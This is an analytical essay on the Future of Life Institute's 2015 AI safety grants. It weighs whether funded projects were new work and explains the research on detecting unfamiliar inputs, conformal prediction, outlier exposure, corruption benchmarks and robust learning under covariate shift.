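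Fuxin Li took a similar approach with deep networks. He started with their vulnerability to adversarial examples, then imagined a robot making a dangerous maneuver because of a wrong prediction. To address this, he proposed estimating how far to trust each prediction. But about half of his proposal was about why training succeeds and how to make it more automatic, which is closer to making AI more capable than to making it safer.

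The weaknesses are still real. Working on a problem that already causes failures has an advantage, because researchers can measure their progress.

### New problems and future machines

Thomas Dietterich presented his $200,000 project as the start of a third stage in the history of AI. Early researchers worked on "known knowns" such as chess, where a program has complete information. From the 1980s, researchers used probability to handle "known unknowns". Dietterich said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that the grant would "launch work on the 'unknown unknowns'", meaning things that a system's designers had not anticipated.

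Dietterich's technical plan is more modest. Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016) records that he proposed "UU-conformal prediction", where UU stands for unknown unknowns. Conformal prediction is an existing technique in which a model gives a set of possible labels designed to contain the right one at a stated rate. Dietterich wanted to combine it with anomaly detection, another established subject. The combination and the emphasis were new. He also wanted systems to first avoid unsafe outcomes and only then pursue their goals, a more definite commitment to safety than most of the other summaries contain.

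Alex Aiken argued for proofs from the likely properties of "any AI system" rather than from predictions about future AI, whose risks he called "extremely hard to characterize" in the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*. Any such system, he argued, would probably be complex software, depend on advanced mathematics, and have bugs that are easy to miss. Together these properties would make such a system "all but impossible to verify empirically", so developers would need proofs.

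The argument is a strong case for proving things about AI software in general, but it supports Aiken's proposal less well. He planned to write several standard algorithms for one kind of probabilistic model and prove them correct, and a future AI system might not use any of them. The lay version is again more ambitious, describing a system that would create inference algorithms automatically and supply the proofs. The technical abstract doesn't mention creating them automatically.

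Ramana Kumar and Steunebrink did not have to stretch their work to fit the call, because both wrote directly about self-improving machines. Steunebrink began with the claim that human-level machines can be built "and indeed that they will be built", the kind of forecast that Aiken avoided. Both projects were clearly on topic, but it was harder for a reviewer to judge whether results about imaginary machines would apply to real ones.

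Kumar dealt with this by promising only a toy model, some understanding of the difficulties, and perhaps more interest in suitable tools among people who work on proof assistants. Steunebrink promised a "widely applicable" method for controlling how such machines grow. He too was building on an existing class of systems, which make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports.

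### What the grantees believed

Benjamin Rubinstein's abstract is about people who have "an incentive to game the system" in online advertising, credit, health analytics and electricity grids. He didn't mention advanced AI. He came closest to the call's long-term aims when he described his software as "a first step towards general-purpose, secure machine learning", which may be a deliberate echo of the call's own "first steps".

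In an interview with Vice after the award, *We Spoke to a Researcher Working to Stop AI from Killing Us*, Rubinstein called data poisoning a "short-term problem". He thought a Terminator scenario was possible in theory but unlikely in his lifetime. He expected small accidents first, perhaps with self-driving cars or robots that care for the elderly, and thought even those would significantly restrict the use of AI.

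Dietterich also publicly disagreed with the more dramatic fears. After Musk's donation, he told Oregon State University that the most realistic risks were basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks. When the awards came out, he welcomed the grants in a statement to Etopia News but rejected the idea that growing capability would be the main reason people lost control of AI. He said ordinary bugs could also make people lose control. Today a programmer can usually stop a faulty program with a keystroke or a restart, but protecting computers against attackers may also make them harder to shut down when something goes wrong.

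So at least these two were not pretending to share their funder's worries to get the money. They thought unreliable software was already dangerous enough. But their sincerity doesn't show whether the research was new, since people can sincerely believe in the importance of work they were going to do anyway.

### A test for relabeled work

People who complain about relabeled research may have either of two things in mind. The research may have little to do with safety, or it may be relevant but likely to happen without the grant. Four questions help to separate the two:

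1. Does the abstract identify a failure that matters more as AI improves?
2. Had the investigator already published the same method?
3. Was a government agency funding the same idea at the time?
4. What would not have happened without the grant?

Only the first question is about relevance. Funders most want an answer to the fourth, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so the second and third provide indirect evidence. An earlier publication alone is weak evidence, because most good researchers build on their own results. An earlier publication together with government money for the same idea is much stronger evidence.

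In the table, "unclear" means that FLI's published project descriptions do not settle the question. The last column is a judgment, based on each proposal, of what the grant was likely to add.

| Project | Failure that matters more as AI improves | Method already published | Government money for the same idea | What the grant probably added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart | Yes: overconfidence in new situations | Yes | Yes, from the NSF | Faster progress on mistakes with unequal costs |
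| Dietterich | Yes: objects and events nobody planned for | Partly | Yes, from the NSF and DARPA, but the dates are unclear | Conformal prediction for unknown classes |
| Platzer | Yes: unsafe decisions by more flexible controllers | Yes, the basic tool | Unclear | Cheaper proofs for AI-based controllers |
| Liang | Yes: silent failure in new conditions | Partly | Unclear | Ways to detect failure during use |
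| Aiken | Yes: bugs that testing misses | Unclear | Unclear | Proofs for standard inference algorithms |
| Rubinstein | Not argued | Unclear | Unclear | General software for testing attacks |
| Ramana Kumar | Yes: machines that wrongly trust their successors | Only as pen-and-paper proofs | Unclear | Working toy models |

Almost every applicant passes the first question, unsurprisingly, since they were writing for a funder who cared about it. Rubinstein fails only because he didn't argue that his subject matters more as people trust learning systems with more decisions, though it clearly does. The question therefore tests the writing as much as the research, and a funder should give it little weight.

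Dietterich's project combined old and new work under one grant. On his web page, Dietterich lists DARPA, the NSF, FLI and the Chinese company Huawei as supporters of his research on anomaly detection. After a year, his team reported that it had continued earlier work by deciding to rebuild its collection of benchmark data sets, partly because reviewers had criticized an earlier draft of a journal article. In the same year, the team took up the new question in the proposal by testing conformal prediction on classes that were missing from the training data, and it began writing a paper about the results.

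Liang's team also did work that neither of his two proposal texts mentions. A later article by the Future of Life Institute describes the team studying how a model's training leads it to a particular prediction, in order to make complex models easier to interpret. A test based on abstracts would miss this work, and would also miss cases where researchers proposed something new but then returned to something familiar.

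The panel was better placed to apply the test than outsiders are, because finalists had to list all their current and pending funding and explain how the proposal fitted into their present research. Those answers bear directly on the second and third questions, but they are not public.

### Ziebart's earlier papers

Ziebart's project is the easiest to check because so much of its background is on record. In his lay summary, he proposed to ask what the worst case could be that "still matches with previous experiences". *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), by Ziebart and his doctoral student Anqi Liu, had already described a classifier built on that question. The classifier makes the predictions that do best against the worst possible labels consistent with statistics from the training data. Where there are no training data, it expresses complete uncertainty by giving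 every label the same probability.

Liu and Ziebart did not present this as AI safety. They had in mind surveys that some groups answer more often than others, medical results from unrepresentative patients, and active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people will label. The NSF had supported the work through a grant on robots that infer people's intentions.

The proposal to FLI went beyond the 2014 paper by covering active learning and allowing different penalties for different mistakes. In his slides for FLI, *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!*, Ziebart (2017) gave an example in which confusing a dog with a cat has a penalty of 1 and confusing a dog with a car has a penalty of 5.

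Much of this was also under way before the FLI projects began in September 2015. Liu, Ziebart and their colleague Lev Reyzin had already applied the method to active learning in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction* (2015). Another 2015 paper from the group dealt with unequal costs. A workshop paper from that summer combined covariate shift, active learning and a different measure of error that counts every mistake equally. In *Robust Classification under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning*, a short account of her doctoral research, Liu (2016) described all this as a single line of work starting in 2014 and acknowledged that the combined version still needed improvement.

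Government money was also available for the extension. On his university page, Ziebart lists an NSF grant shared with Reyzin, "Robust Optimization of Loss Functions with Application to Active Learning". A loss function is the rule that assigns penalties to mistakes, so the title covers much of what he proposed to FLI. The NSF numbers its grants by the fiscal year of the proposal, and this grant's number begins with 15, so the proposal dates from between October 2014 and September 2015. Ziebart credited both this grant and the earlier one on robots in his 2017 slides for FLI.

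Judged by the second and third questions, this was largely a continuation of earlier work. Some of the work FLI had funded did follow. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) extended the method to a general class of loss functions under covariate shift. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) allowed the classifier to use much richer descriptions of the data, an extension Liu had already listed as work in progress in her account of her thesis. That paper mentions safety once, recommending robust methods where "robustness or safety is a concern" and conditions have changed a lot.

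FLI's grant helped support Liu's thesis, according to the slides. It came to $134,247 over three years, or about $45,000 a year, which is less than Open Philanthropy's estimate of the full cost of a doctoral student. The grant probably paid for more of the time of a student who was already working on a useful problem. That may not have been the best use of scarce safety money, especially since the NSF was also willing to fund this kind of research. The NSF later gave Ziebart $500,000 for related work on adversarial learning, which UIC Today's *Computer scientist honored with NSF CAREER award* presented as a way to make autonomous vehicles safer.

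### Open Philanthropy's concern and the case against it

In its 2017 review of the grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that only nominally addressed AI safety. It worried that some researchers were continuing work they would have done anyway, instead of trying to identify or solve open problems in controlling AI or making it reliable. It named no projects because it had not examined them in depth and did not want to damage anyone's reputation unfairly.

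In the same review, Open Philanthropy thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. It was less positive about six policy and strategy projects, and thought at least some of them would probably have gone ahead anyway. Two more grants went to training programs that Open Philanthropy also supported separately.

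The last group of eight grants went to people or organizations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that had taken an early interest in AI risk. These grants complicate the complaint about academics, because the recipients clearly cared about AI safety, yet Open Philanthropy thought they would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without FLI's money. Their commitment made them likely to do the work anyway, so a funder who selects for commitment may end up paying for research that would have happened regardless.

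If these groups don't overlap, they account for 29 of the 37 projects. The other eight got no verdict. Some of them may be the ones that worried Open Philanthropy, but that is a guess.

The best defense of the grantees is that they did what FLI had asked. FLI's call was for near-term first steps, and two of its criteria, the team's qualifications and the feasibility of the research, favored people who already had a working method. FLI was open to newcomers, but with so few specialists in AI safety, the realistic choice was often between an expert adapting an existing tool and a beginner without one. If Platzer had set KeYmaera aside to prove his originality, he would have had to spend the $200,000 building a replacement for it.

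Getting such people to think about safety at all was also a benefit. Open Philanthropy counted this among the competition's likely achievements, although it could not say how large the effect was. A professor who has to explain to a safety funder why covariate shift is dangerous may choose problems differently afterward.

This answers the complaint about relevance fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the research would have happened anyway, because inviting researchers to continue existing work doesn't make that work depend on the grant. In the public texts of their proposals, none of the eight researchers who worked on near-term problems explained what the second step would be, or how a result about 2015 systems would carry over to much more capable ones. FLI could have asked for a paragraph on that. It could also have asked each applicant what they would do over the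 next year if they were turned down, and compared the answer with their list of other funding.

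## Detecting inputs a system was never trained for

Biologists judge the health of a stream partly by the insects in water samples, and Thomas Dietterich had helped build software that identifies the insects from images. Samples usually include some species that were missing from the training images. The software has no label for them, so it counts each specimen as one of the species it was trained on, and the biologists may misjudge the stream's health.

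The open category problem arises because a classifier trained on a fixed list of classes must assign every object to one of them, even an object that belongs to none. In Revathi Kumar's profile of his FLI project, Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object. He proposed computing an anomaly score for each object, which measures how much the object differs from the training data, and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The car could then take a safe action chosen in advance, such as pulling over. The team needed good anomaly scores and a threshold that would catch nearly all unfamiliar objects without constant false alarms.

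### Isolation forests

The team computed most of its scores with isolation forests, which other researchers had introduced in 2008. To build each tree in the forest, a program picks a random feature, such as body length, and splits the data at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part until every point is by itself.

Random cuts tend to isolate unusual points early. Suppose five insects measure 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 millimeters. The first cut falls between 1 and 100, and with probability 96/99 it falls between 4 and 100, which isolates the 100-millimeter insect. Isolating the 3-millimeter insect takes at least two cuts, one on each side. A forest needs no labels. It averages the number of cuts each point takes over many random trees and gives points with a low average a high anomaly score.

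Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, compared isolation forests with seven other detectors. They started from 19 public data sets and treated some of the data in each as normal and the rest as anomalous. They then generated 25,685 test sets, varying how rare the anomalies were, how closely they resembled normal points, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant features the data contained. Dietterich's team rebuilt this benchmark during the grant.

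Isolation forests did best overall. They rated a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal point about 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the worst detector and 50 percent for guessing. These averages exclude the 41 percent of test sets on which no detector clearly beat guessing.

But the ranking depended heavily on the tests. Isolation forests came fourth on this measure when no irrelevant features were added, and their lead grew when many were. Dietterich (2020) suggested that averaging over a large forest cancels out much of the effect of irrelevant features. The original data set also explained much more of the variation in scores than the detector did. To show how easily a researcher could exploit this, Emmott and colleagues picked four of the 19 data sets so that other detectors would outperform isolation forests.

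The paper first appeared in March 2015, before FLI chose its winners. The later version that credits FLI and DARPA cites work from 2016, so FLI helped pay for the reworking but not the original idea.

### How few examples a detector needs

The team also measured how performance changed with the amount of training data. Several detectors did surprisingly well with 500 to 2,000 examples but got worse as the team added more.

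The quick start was puzzling because the obvious way to find anomalies needs much more data as the number of features grows. That method is to estimate the probability density of the data and flag points where it is low. The error of a standard density estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the number of examples and d the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.4 times as much data with one feature and 64 times as much with 20.

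In 2016 Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues offered an explanation in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, arguing that many good detectors in effect look for rare patterns and never estimate the density at each point. A pattern h might be "longer than 10 millimeters and pale". Let P(h) be the probability that a data point fits the pattern, and U(h) the probability that it would fit if the data were spread evenly. The ratio f(h) = P(h)/U(h) measures how common the pattern is compared with chance. A point is anomalous if it fits any pattern with f(h) at or below a threshold τ.

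Estimating f(h) only requires counting. Siddiqui and colleagues applied Hoeffding's inequality, the same result that bounds the error of a spam filter's test score, to all the patterns at once. They showed that it is enough to have

N ≥ (2 / (ε² U_min²)) × ln(2|H| / δ)

where |H| is the number of patterns and U_min is the smallest U(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, their simple algorithm then flags every point that fits a pattern with f(h) ≤ τ and passes every point whose patterns all have f(h) above τ + ε. The number of patterns matters only through its logarithm. With δ = 0.05, going from a thousand patterns to a million raises the required N by about 65 percent. They proved a similar result for infinite families of patterns, including the boxes that isolation trees cut out.

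The formula explains why adding features need not sharply increase the amount of data required, but it doesn't predict the figure of 500 to 2,000. If the smallest pattern covers 1 percent of the space, 1/U_min² alone is 10,000. The formula also doesn't explain the later decline, which the team was still studying in 2016. The theorem covers an idealized algorithm, whereas *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) analyzed the forests themselves, modeling tree growth as a random walk to get a formula for each point's expected depth.

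### Conformal prediction and new classes

Conformal prediction, the technique that Dietterich had proposed to extend, works as follows for an error rate of 5 percent:

1. Train a classifier on part of the labeled data and hold back the rest.
2. For each held-back example, compute how badly it fits its own label.
3. For each class, record the value that 95 percent of these scores do not exceed.
4. Give a new object every label whose score is within that class's limit.

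If a new beetle comes from the same source as the held-back beetles, its score will be within the beetle limit about 95 percent of the time, so the set will contain "beetle" equally often. A set with several labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set means no label fits.

The guarantee doesn't cover a species missing from the training data, because the correct label isn't one the system can choose. The best possible output is an empty set. To see how often the system produces one, the team defined the ambiguity of a prediction as (s − 1)/(k − 1), where s is the number of labels in the set and k is the number of known classes. A single label scores 0, a set of all the labels scores 1, and an empty set scores slightly below 0.

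The team then withheld some classes from training and tested classifiers on objects from those classes. According to Revathi Kumar's profile, training a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) on more data made it very confident that the new objects belonged to known classes. The profile calls these "terrible results". A deep network trained on photographs behaved similarly when the team showed it small pictures from the computer game NetHack.

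In *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017) judged a test on handwritten digits less harshly, since ambiguity was below zero, though "far from perfect". They still concluded that standard conformal prediction cannot reliably detect new classes. A likely reason is that a classifier trained on more data learns to separate the known classes more sharply, but its training does not discourage confidence about anything else. They planned to run an anomaly detector first and use ordinary conformal prediction only on objects that passed it.

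### Choosing the alarm threshold

The remaining problem was choosing the threshold. Because the objects are new, a team has no labeled examples with which to measure how many of them a threshold catches. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that doesn't need such examples. (Si Liu, the lead author, is not the Anqi Liu who worked with Ziebart, and PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The method needs a sample of only known objects, an unlabeled sample that also contains some new ones, and an estimate of *a*, the share of new objects in the unlabeled sample. A biologist may well be able to estimate *a* from experience.

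Write F(t) for the fraction of a group with anomaly scores at or below t. The unlabeled sample is a mixture, so

F_mixture(t) = (1 − a) × F_known(t) + a × F_novel(t)

Anyone can measure F_mixture and F_known directly. Solving for the remaining term gives

F_novel(t) = (F_mixture(t) − (1 − a) × F_known(t)) / a

This is the fraction of new objects that a threshold at t would miss, and computing it doesn't require identifying a single one of them. Suppose a = 0.1, and 95 percent of known objects and 85.6 percent of the mixture score below the threshold. Then F_novel = (0.856 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.01, so the system misses 1 percent of new objects. In a mixture of 10,000 objects, the counts are:

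| | Known | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 8,550 | 10 | 8,560 |
| Alarm | 450 | 990 | 1,440 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The 450 false alarms are 5 percent of the known objects. The algorithm computes F_novel at every score in the two samples. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms, so the algorithm picks the highest one at which the estimated miss rate is no more than a target q. With enough data, the miss rate stays within the target even if the anomaly detector is poor, but a poor detector raises many more false alarms.

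### The cost of not knowing the share

An overestimate of a is safe. If the true share is 0.1 and the user enters 0.12, the formula above gives a miss rate of 16.7 percent instead of 1 percent. The algorithm responds by lowering the threshold and catching more. In general, for an entered share a′ greater than a, the formula returns

(a/a′) × F_novel(t) + (1 − a/a′) × F_known(t)

which is a blend of new and known objects. Known objects usually have lower scores, so the blend makes the miss rate look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues proved that their guarantee survives an overestimate as long as the detector doesn't tend to score new objects lower than known ones.

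An overestimate can cause many false alarms, though. With a′ = 0.12, one sixth of the blend consists of known objects. To bring the apparent miss rate down to 1 percent, at most 6 percent of known objects can stay below the threshold, so at least 94 percent will raise false alarms, however good the detector is. With a target of 5 percent, at least 70 percent will. An underestimate is worse for safety. With a′ = 0.09, the formula gives an impossible miss rate of about −9 percent, and the algorithm would raise the threshold and miss more unknown objects.

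Sampling errors cause a similar problem because the formula divides by a. If chance raises the measured mixture figure from 85.6 to 86.1 percent, the estimated miss rate rises from 1 to 6 percent. An error in F_mixture grows by a factor of 1/a and an error in F_known by (1 − a)/a. In the worst case, the combined factor is (2 − a)/a, which is 19 when a = 0.1 and 199 when a = 0.01.

The same factor appears, squared, in the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most q + ε if each sample contains more than

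n = ½ × ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − a)/a)²

examples. For a = 0.1, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 490,000 examples in each sample. For a = 0.01 it is about 54 million.

### What the experiments found

The algorithm performed much better in tests than the theorem guarantees. In one test by Liu and colleagues on artificial data, with a = 0.1 and a target of catching 98 percent of new objects, it caught 97.5 percent on average with 10,000 examples in each sample. Guaranteeing that rate under the theorem would have required about 860,000. The algorithm did worse when new objects were rarer (a = 0.01), catching 93 percent with 10,000 examples and only 71 percent with 100.

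On six standard data sets, with a detection target of 95 percent, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6 to 26.9 percent. The algorithm came very close to the target on three of these sets and on two sets of images, but the images produced more false alarms. Liu and colleagues also tried overestimating the value of *a* by at most one percentage point, which raised detection by 1 to 5 points and false alarms by as much as 34 points.

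In the profile, Dietterich said that the method would, with high probability, find 99 percent of "these new objects". The guarantee covers only new objects from the same source as those in the unlabeled sample. If that sample comes from highways around the world, the guarantee doesn't cover a vehicle that someone invents next year. The 99 percent is also an average, so a system could reach it and still miss every member of one rare kind. Liu and colleagues said that the guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose objects that the detector will miss. Fuxin Li's FLI project built a separate detector for adversarial images.

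In a longer journal version, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed data budget between the two samples and tested nine ways to estimate *a* when no upper bound on it is known. Those estimates address what is probably the method's biggest practical weakness, its reliance on knowing such a bound.

A system that detects an unfamiliar input also needs a safe way to respond. Dietterich thought that "removing energy from the system" is generally wise, but braking hard for an unfamiliar patch of snow on an icy road could cause a crash. Percy Liang's FLI-funded group studied predictors that abstain when they cannot answer reliably, which works if someone else can take over. Fern and colleagues listed, as a question for future collaborations, how to prove that the detector and the safety action are safe together.

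### Outlier exposure

Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at Berkeley who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the 2018 paper. He and Dietterich went on to write two papers about deep networks. Both papers acknowledge a grant from FLI and no other research grant, whereas the threshold paper also credits Huawei and the NSF. The two papers don't specify which FLI grant it was, but it was probably Dietterich's.

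Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained networks to be unsure about unfamiliar things. They showed each network its usual labeled images along with a large, varied collection of unrelated ones, and minimized

(error on labeled images) + λ × (distance from equal probabilities on unrelated images)

A network with ten classes therefore learns to give each class a probability of about 10 percent when an image fits none of them. The anomaly score is higher when the network is less confident in its top class. Setting λ to 0.5 for images hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The table shows the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95 percent of the outliers, averaged over several kinds of outlier that the networks had not seen in training.

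| Known images | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| 200 kinds of object (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

These are large improvements for a simple change, and the training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. A network trained on house numbers, with natural photographs as outliers, got better at detecting emojis. The training outliers did have to be varied. Photographs with added noise were useless because the network memorized the noise. Unlike the threshold algorithm, outlier exposure has no guarantee, and nobody can tell in advance whether a collection is varied enough. A follow-up, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), examined how much a detector can learn from a few outlier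 images, one, or none.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that a density model trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images. It ranked a house number as more unusual than a CIFAR-10 image only 16 percent of the time, much worse than guessing. Outlier exposure raised this to 76 percent.

### Corrupted images

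Often the object is familiar but the image is degraded. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) measured how well networks cope with fog, snow, blur, noise and similar damage. They created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Researchers were not supposed to train networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to test how networks handle corruptions absent from their training.

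For each kind of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The network's score is the average over all 15 kinds, in percent, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a more recent network, scored 76.7, but it was also much better on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. When they measured only how much corruption raised the error rate, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. It was more accurate than AlexNet but no less sensitive to corruption. Some newer and larger designs did improve on both measures, with the best reaching 62.2 and 80.1.

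A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tested whether predictions stay the same under tiny changes that were not chosen to fool the model. When an image grew or shrank slightly from one frame to the next, a smaller ResNet's prediction changed 15.6 percent of the time.

Both benchmarks use artificial damage, which is easy to produce and repeat but may differ from real conditions such as fog on a road. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who argue that ImageNet-C often understates robustness because it treats every corrupted image as unexpected, even when a system meets the same corruption repeatedly and could adapt to it.

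### Where detection stands in 2026

For data in tables, new research still builds on isolation forests. *RIFT* (October 2026) proposes another detector based on isolation trees and cites the 2013 predecessor of the Oregon State benchmark. Researchers also still disagree about how to compare detectors, as the title of *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) indicates.

Unfamiliar inputs have been harder to detect with deep networks. In the abstract of his talk *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich said that looking for outliers "has not worked well in deep learning". The best results came from methods that use a network's logits, the raw class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. He hypothesizes that these methods detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. If he is right, they could miss an unfamiliar machine in a picture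 that also shows a familiar dog.

Language models change the problem because they have no fixed list of classes. Unlike an insect classifier, a chatbot can answer "I don't know". But unfamiliar inputs are much harder to define for a language model, because its training text covers almost every subject and outsiders rarely know exactly what was in it.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on small language models in 2018. With the threshold set to detect 90 percent of outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 48.5 percent to about 1 percent for a model that predicts whole words, but only from 99 to 89 percent for one that predicts single characters. The test measured how well the method recognized text from a different source, which is not the main worry with a chatbot. A good model can easily answer a question full of typing errors, even though the text is improbable, but it may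 invent details when asked a fluent, ordinary-looking question about a court case that never happened. Searching the web helps with missing facts if the model detects when a search is needed.

Researchers can also apply conformal prediction to a chatbot's answers, for example by deleting doubtful statements until the rest meet a stated error rate. That rate holds only for questions like those used to set the threshold for deletion. Dietterich's team faced the same limitation with new classes.

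The threshold algorithm suits narrower tasks, such as flagging unusual requests to a chatbot for review. If one request in a thousand should be flagged, the theorem requires about 5.5 billion examples in each sample, with the same ε and δ as before. A filter might work well with far fewer, as the algorithm did in the experiments, but it would lack the theorem's guarantee. People who want to get past the filter will also change their requests once they learn what it catches.

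## Learning that holds up when conditions change

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs helps when a person or a backup system can take over. Brian Ziebart in Chicago and Percy Liang at Stanford instead tried to improve the predictions themselves. They wanted models that do as well as possible in the worst case consistent with the training data, whereas ordinary training minimizes average error on the training examples.

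Ziebart and Liang modeled the worst case differently. Ziebart assumed that developers know what inputs a system will receive but not the correct labels, so he let an imaginary adversary choose the labels. Liang planned to let the adversary choose the operating conditions.

### A game over the labels

Suppose the developers who train the spam filter at a law firm and sell it to a hospital can also collect unlabeled email from the hospital. An email x has density p(x) at the law firm and q(x) at the hospital. Under covariate shift, only these densities differ.

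The standard correction, importance weighting, counts each training email q(x)/p(x) times. With unlimited data this gives the right answer, but with limited data a few emails can carry most of the weight. If 99 training emails have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, that one email has about half the total weight, and a wrong label on it can make the filter much less accurate.

Liu and Ziebart proposed a game instead in 2014, the year before the FLI grant. A predictor first chooses label probabilities P̂(y | x). An adversary then chooses the "true" label probabilities P̌(y | x) that hurt the predictor most on the hospital's email:

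min over P̂, max over P̌ of E[−log P̂(y | x)], where x follows q and y follows P̌

The adversary's labels must reproduce certain averages from the law firm's labeled email, such as the share of messages that are spam and contain the word "invoice". The predictor does best by matching the adversary's probabilities. The solution is therefore the set of label probabilities that fits the law firm's averages while being as uncertain as possible about the hospital's email.

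### Why confidence shrinks

Uncertainty about the label of x is the entropy H of its label probabilities. It counts in proportion to q(x), because the hospital's email determines the loss. The averages constrain the label of x only in proportion to p(x), because they come from the law firm. If f(x, y) lists the features in the averages and θ holds a price for violating each one, the solution at each x maximizes

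q(x) × H + p(x) × Σ P(y | x) θ·f(x, y)

where the sum runs over the labels y. Dividing by q(x) leaves the maximum in the same place, and calculus then gives

P(y | x) = exp[(p(x)/q(x)) × θ·f(x, y)] / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without the factor p(x)/q(x), this is the formula for logistic regression, a standard classifier. The factor shrinks the evidence wherever training data are scarce compared with the data in use. The adversary can scramble the labels of emails that the law firm almost never receives, because doing so hardly changes the law firm's averages.

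Suppose the evidence θ·f favors "spam" with log-odds of 4. The confidence is then 1/(1 + e^(−4r)), where r is the ratio p(x)/q(x).

| Ratio of training to deployment density | Log-odds after scaling | Confidence in "spam" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 51% |

A prescription that is 100 times as common at the hospital as at the law firm now gets a confidence of 51 percent, whereas an ordinary filter might give it 98 percent.

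Training adjusts θ until the filter's predictions on the law firm's email reproduce the averages there, and it needs no labels from the hospital. The method also limits overconfidence, because with high probability the average loss in use is no larger than the predictor's average reported uncertainty. In one small artificial example from Anqi Liu and colleagues, the reported uncertainty was 0.93 and the actual loss was 0.74.

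### Smaller losses, similar accuracy

The same team tested a version that uses kernels, a technique for giving a classifier many more features with little extra computation. In most of the experiments, they drew 200 training and 200 test examples from different parts of a data set and repeated this 20 times. For abalone, a shellfish, they trained on infants and tested on adults. For handwritten digits, they used 2,000 training and 2,000 test examples and added noise to the test images.

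The table shows the loss in bits, where lower is better. A model loses 1 bit when it gives the correct label a probability of 50 percent, and 6.6 bits when that probability is 1 percent. "Guessing" means giving every label the same probability. All three methods used kernels.

| Data | Guessing | Robust | Ordinary | Importance-weighted | Accuracy, robust | Accuracy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
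| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 | 16.41 | 87.69 | 38% | 37% |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 | 9.62 | 83.75 | 71% | 70% |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 | 205.27 | 111.57 | 33% | 30% |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 | 8.52 | 6.91 | 46% | 43% |
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 88% | 86% |
| Digits, 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 87% | 85% |

The ordinary and importance-weighted models had huge losses on the first four data sets because they often made wrong predictions with near-total confidence. The robust model avoided this, but mostly by making predictions with low confidence. Its loss on abalone was no better than guessing, and its accuracy was only 1 to 3 points above the ordinary model's throughout. The robust model is still valuable if someone else can handle the uncertain cases, but it helps much less when a system has to act on its best guess.

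The caution can also be excessive. On Segment, the robust model picked the correct label 71 percent of the time, but its loss of 2.53 bits corresponds to giving that label a probability of about 17 percent.

Scoring the game by mistakes instead of log loss improves accuracy somewhat more. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* compared this version with and without the correction for the shift. On four small data sets, the correction raised accuracy by 1.2 to 4.6 points, with the largest gain on spam, from 71.1 to 75.7 percent.

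### Too many features

The caution gets worse as the number of features grows. Suppose an email has 20 independent features, each only slightly less common in training than in use, with a ratio of 0.8. The ratio for the whole email is 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 0.012, which reduces 98 percent confidence to 51 percent.

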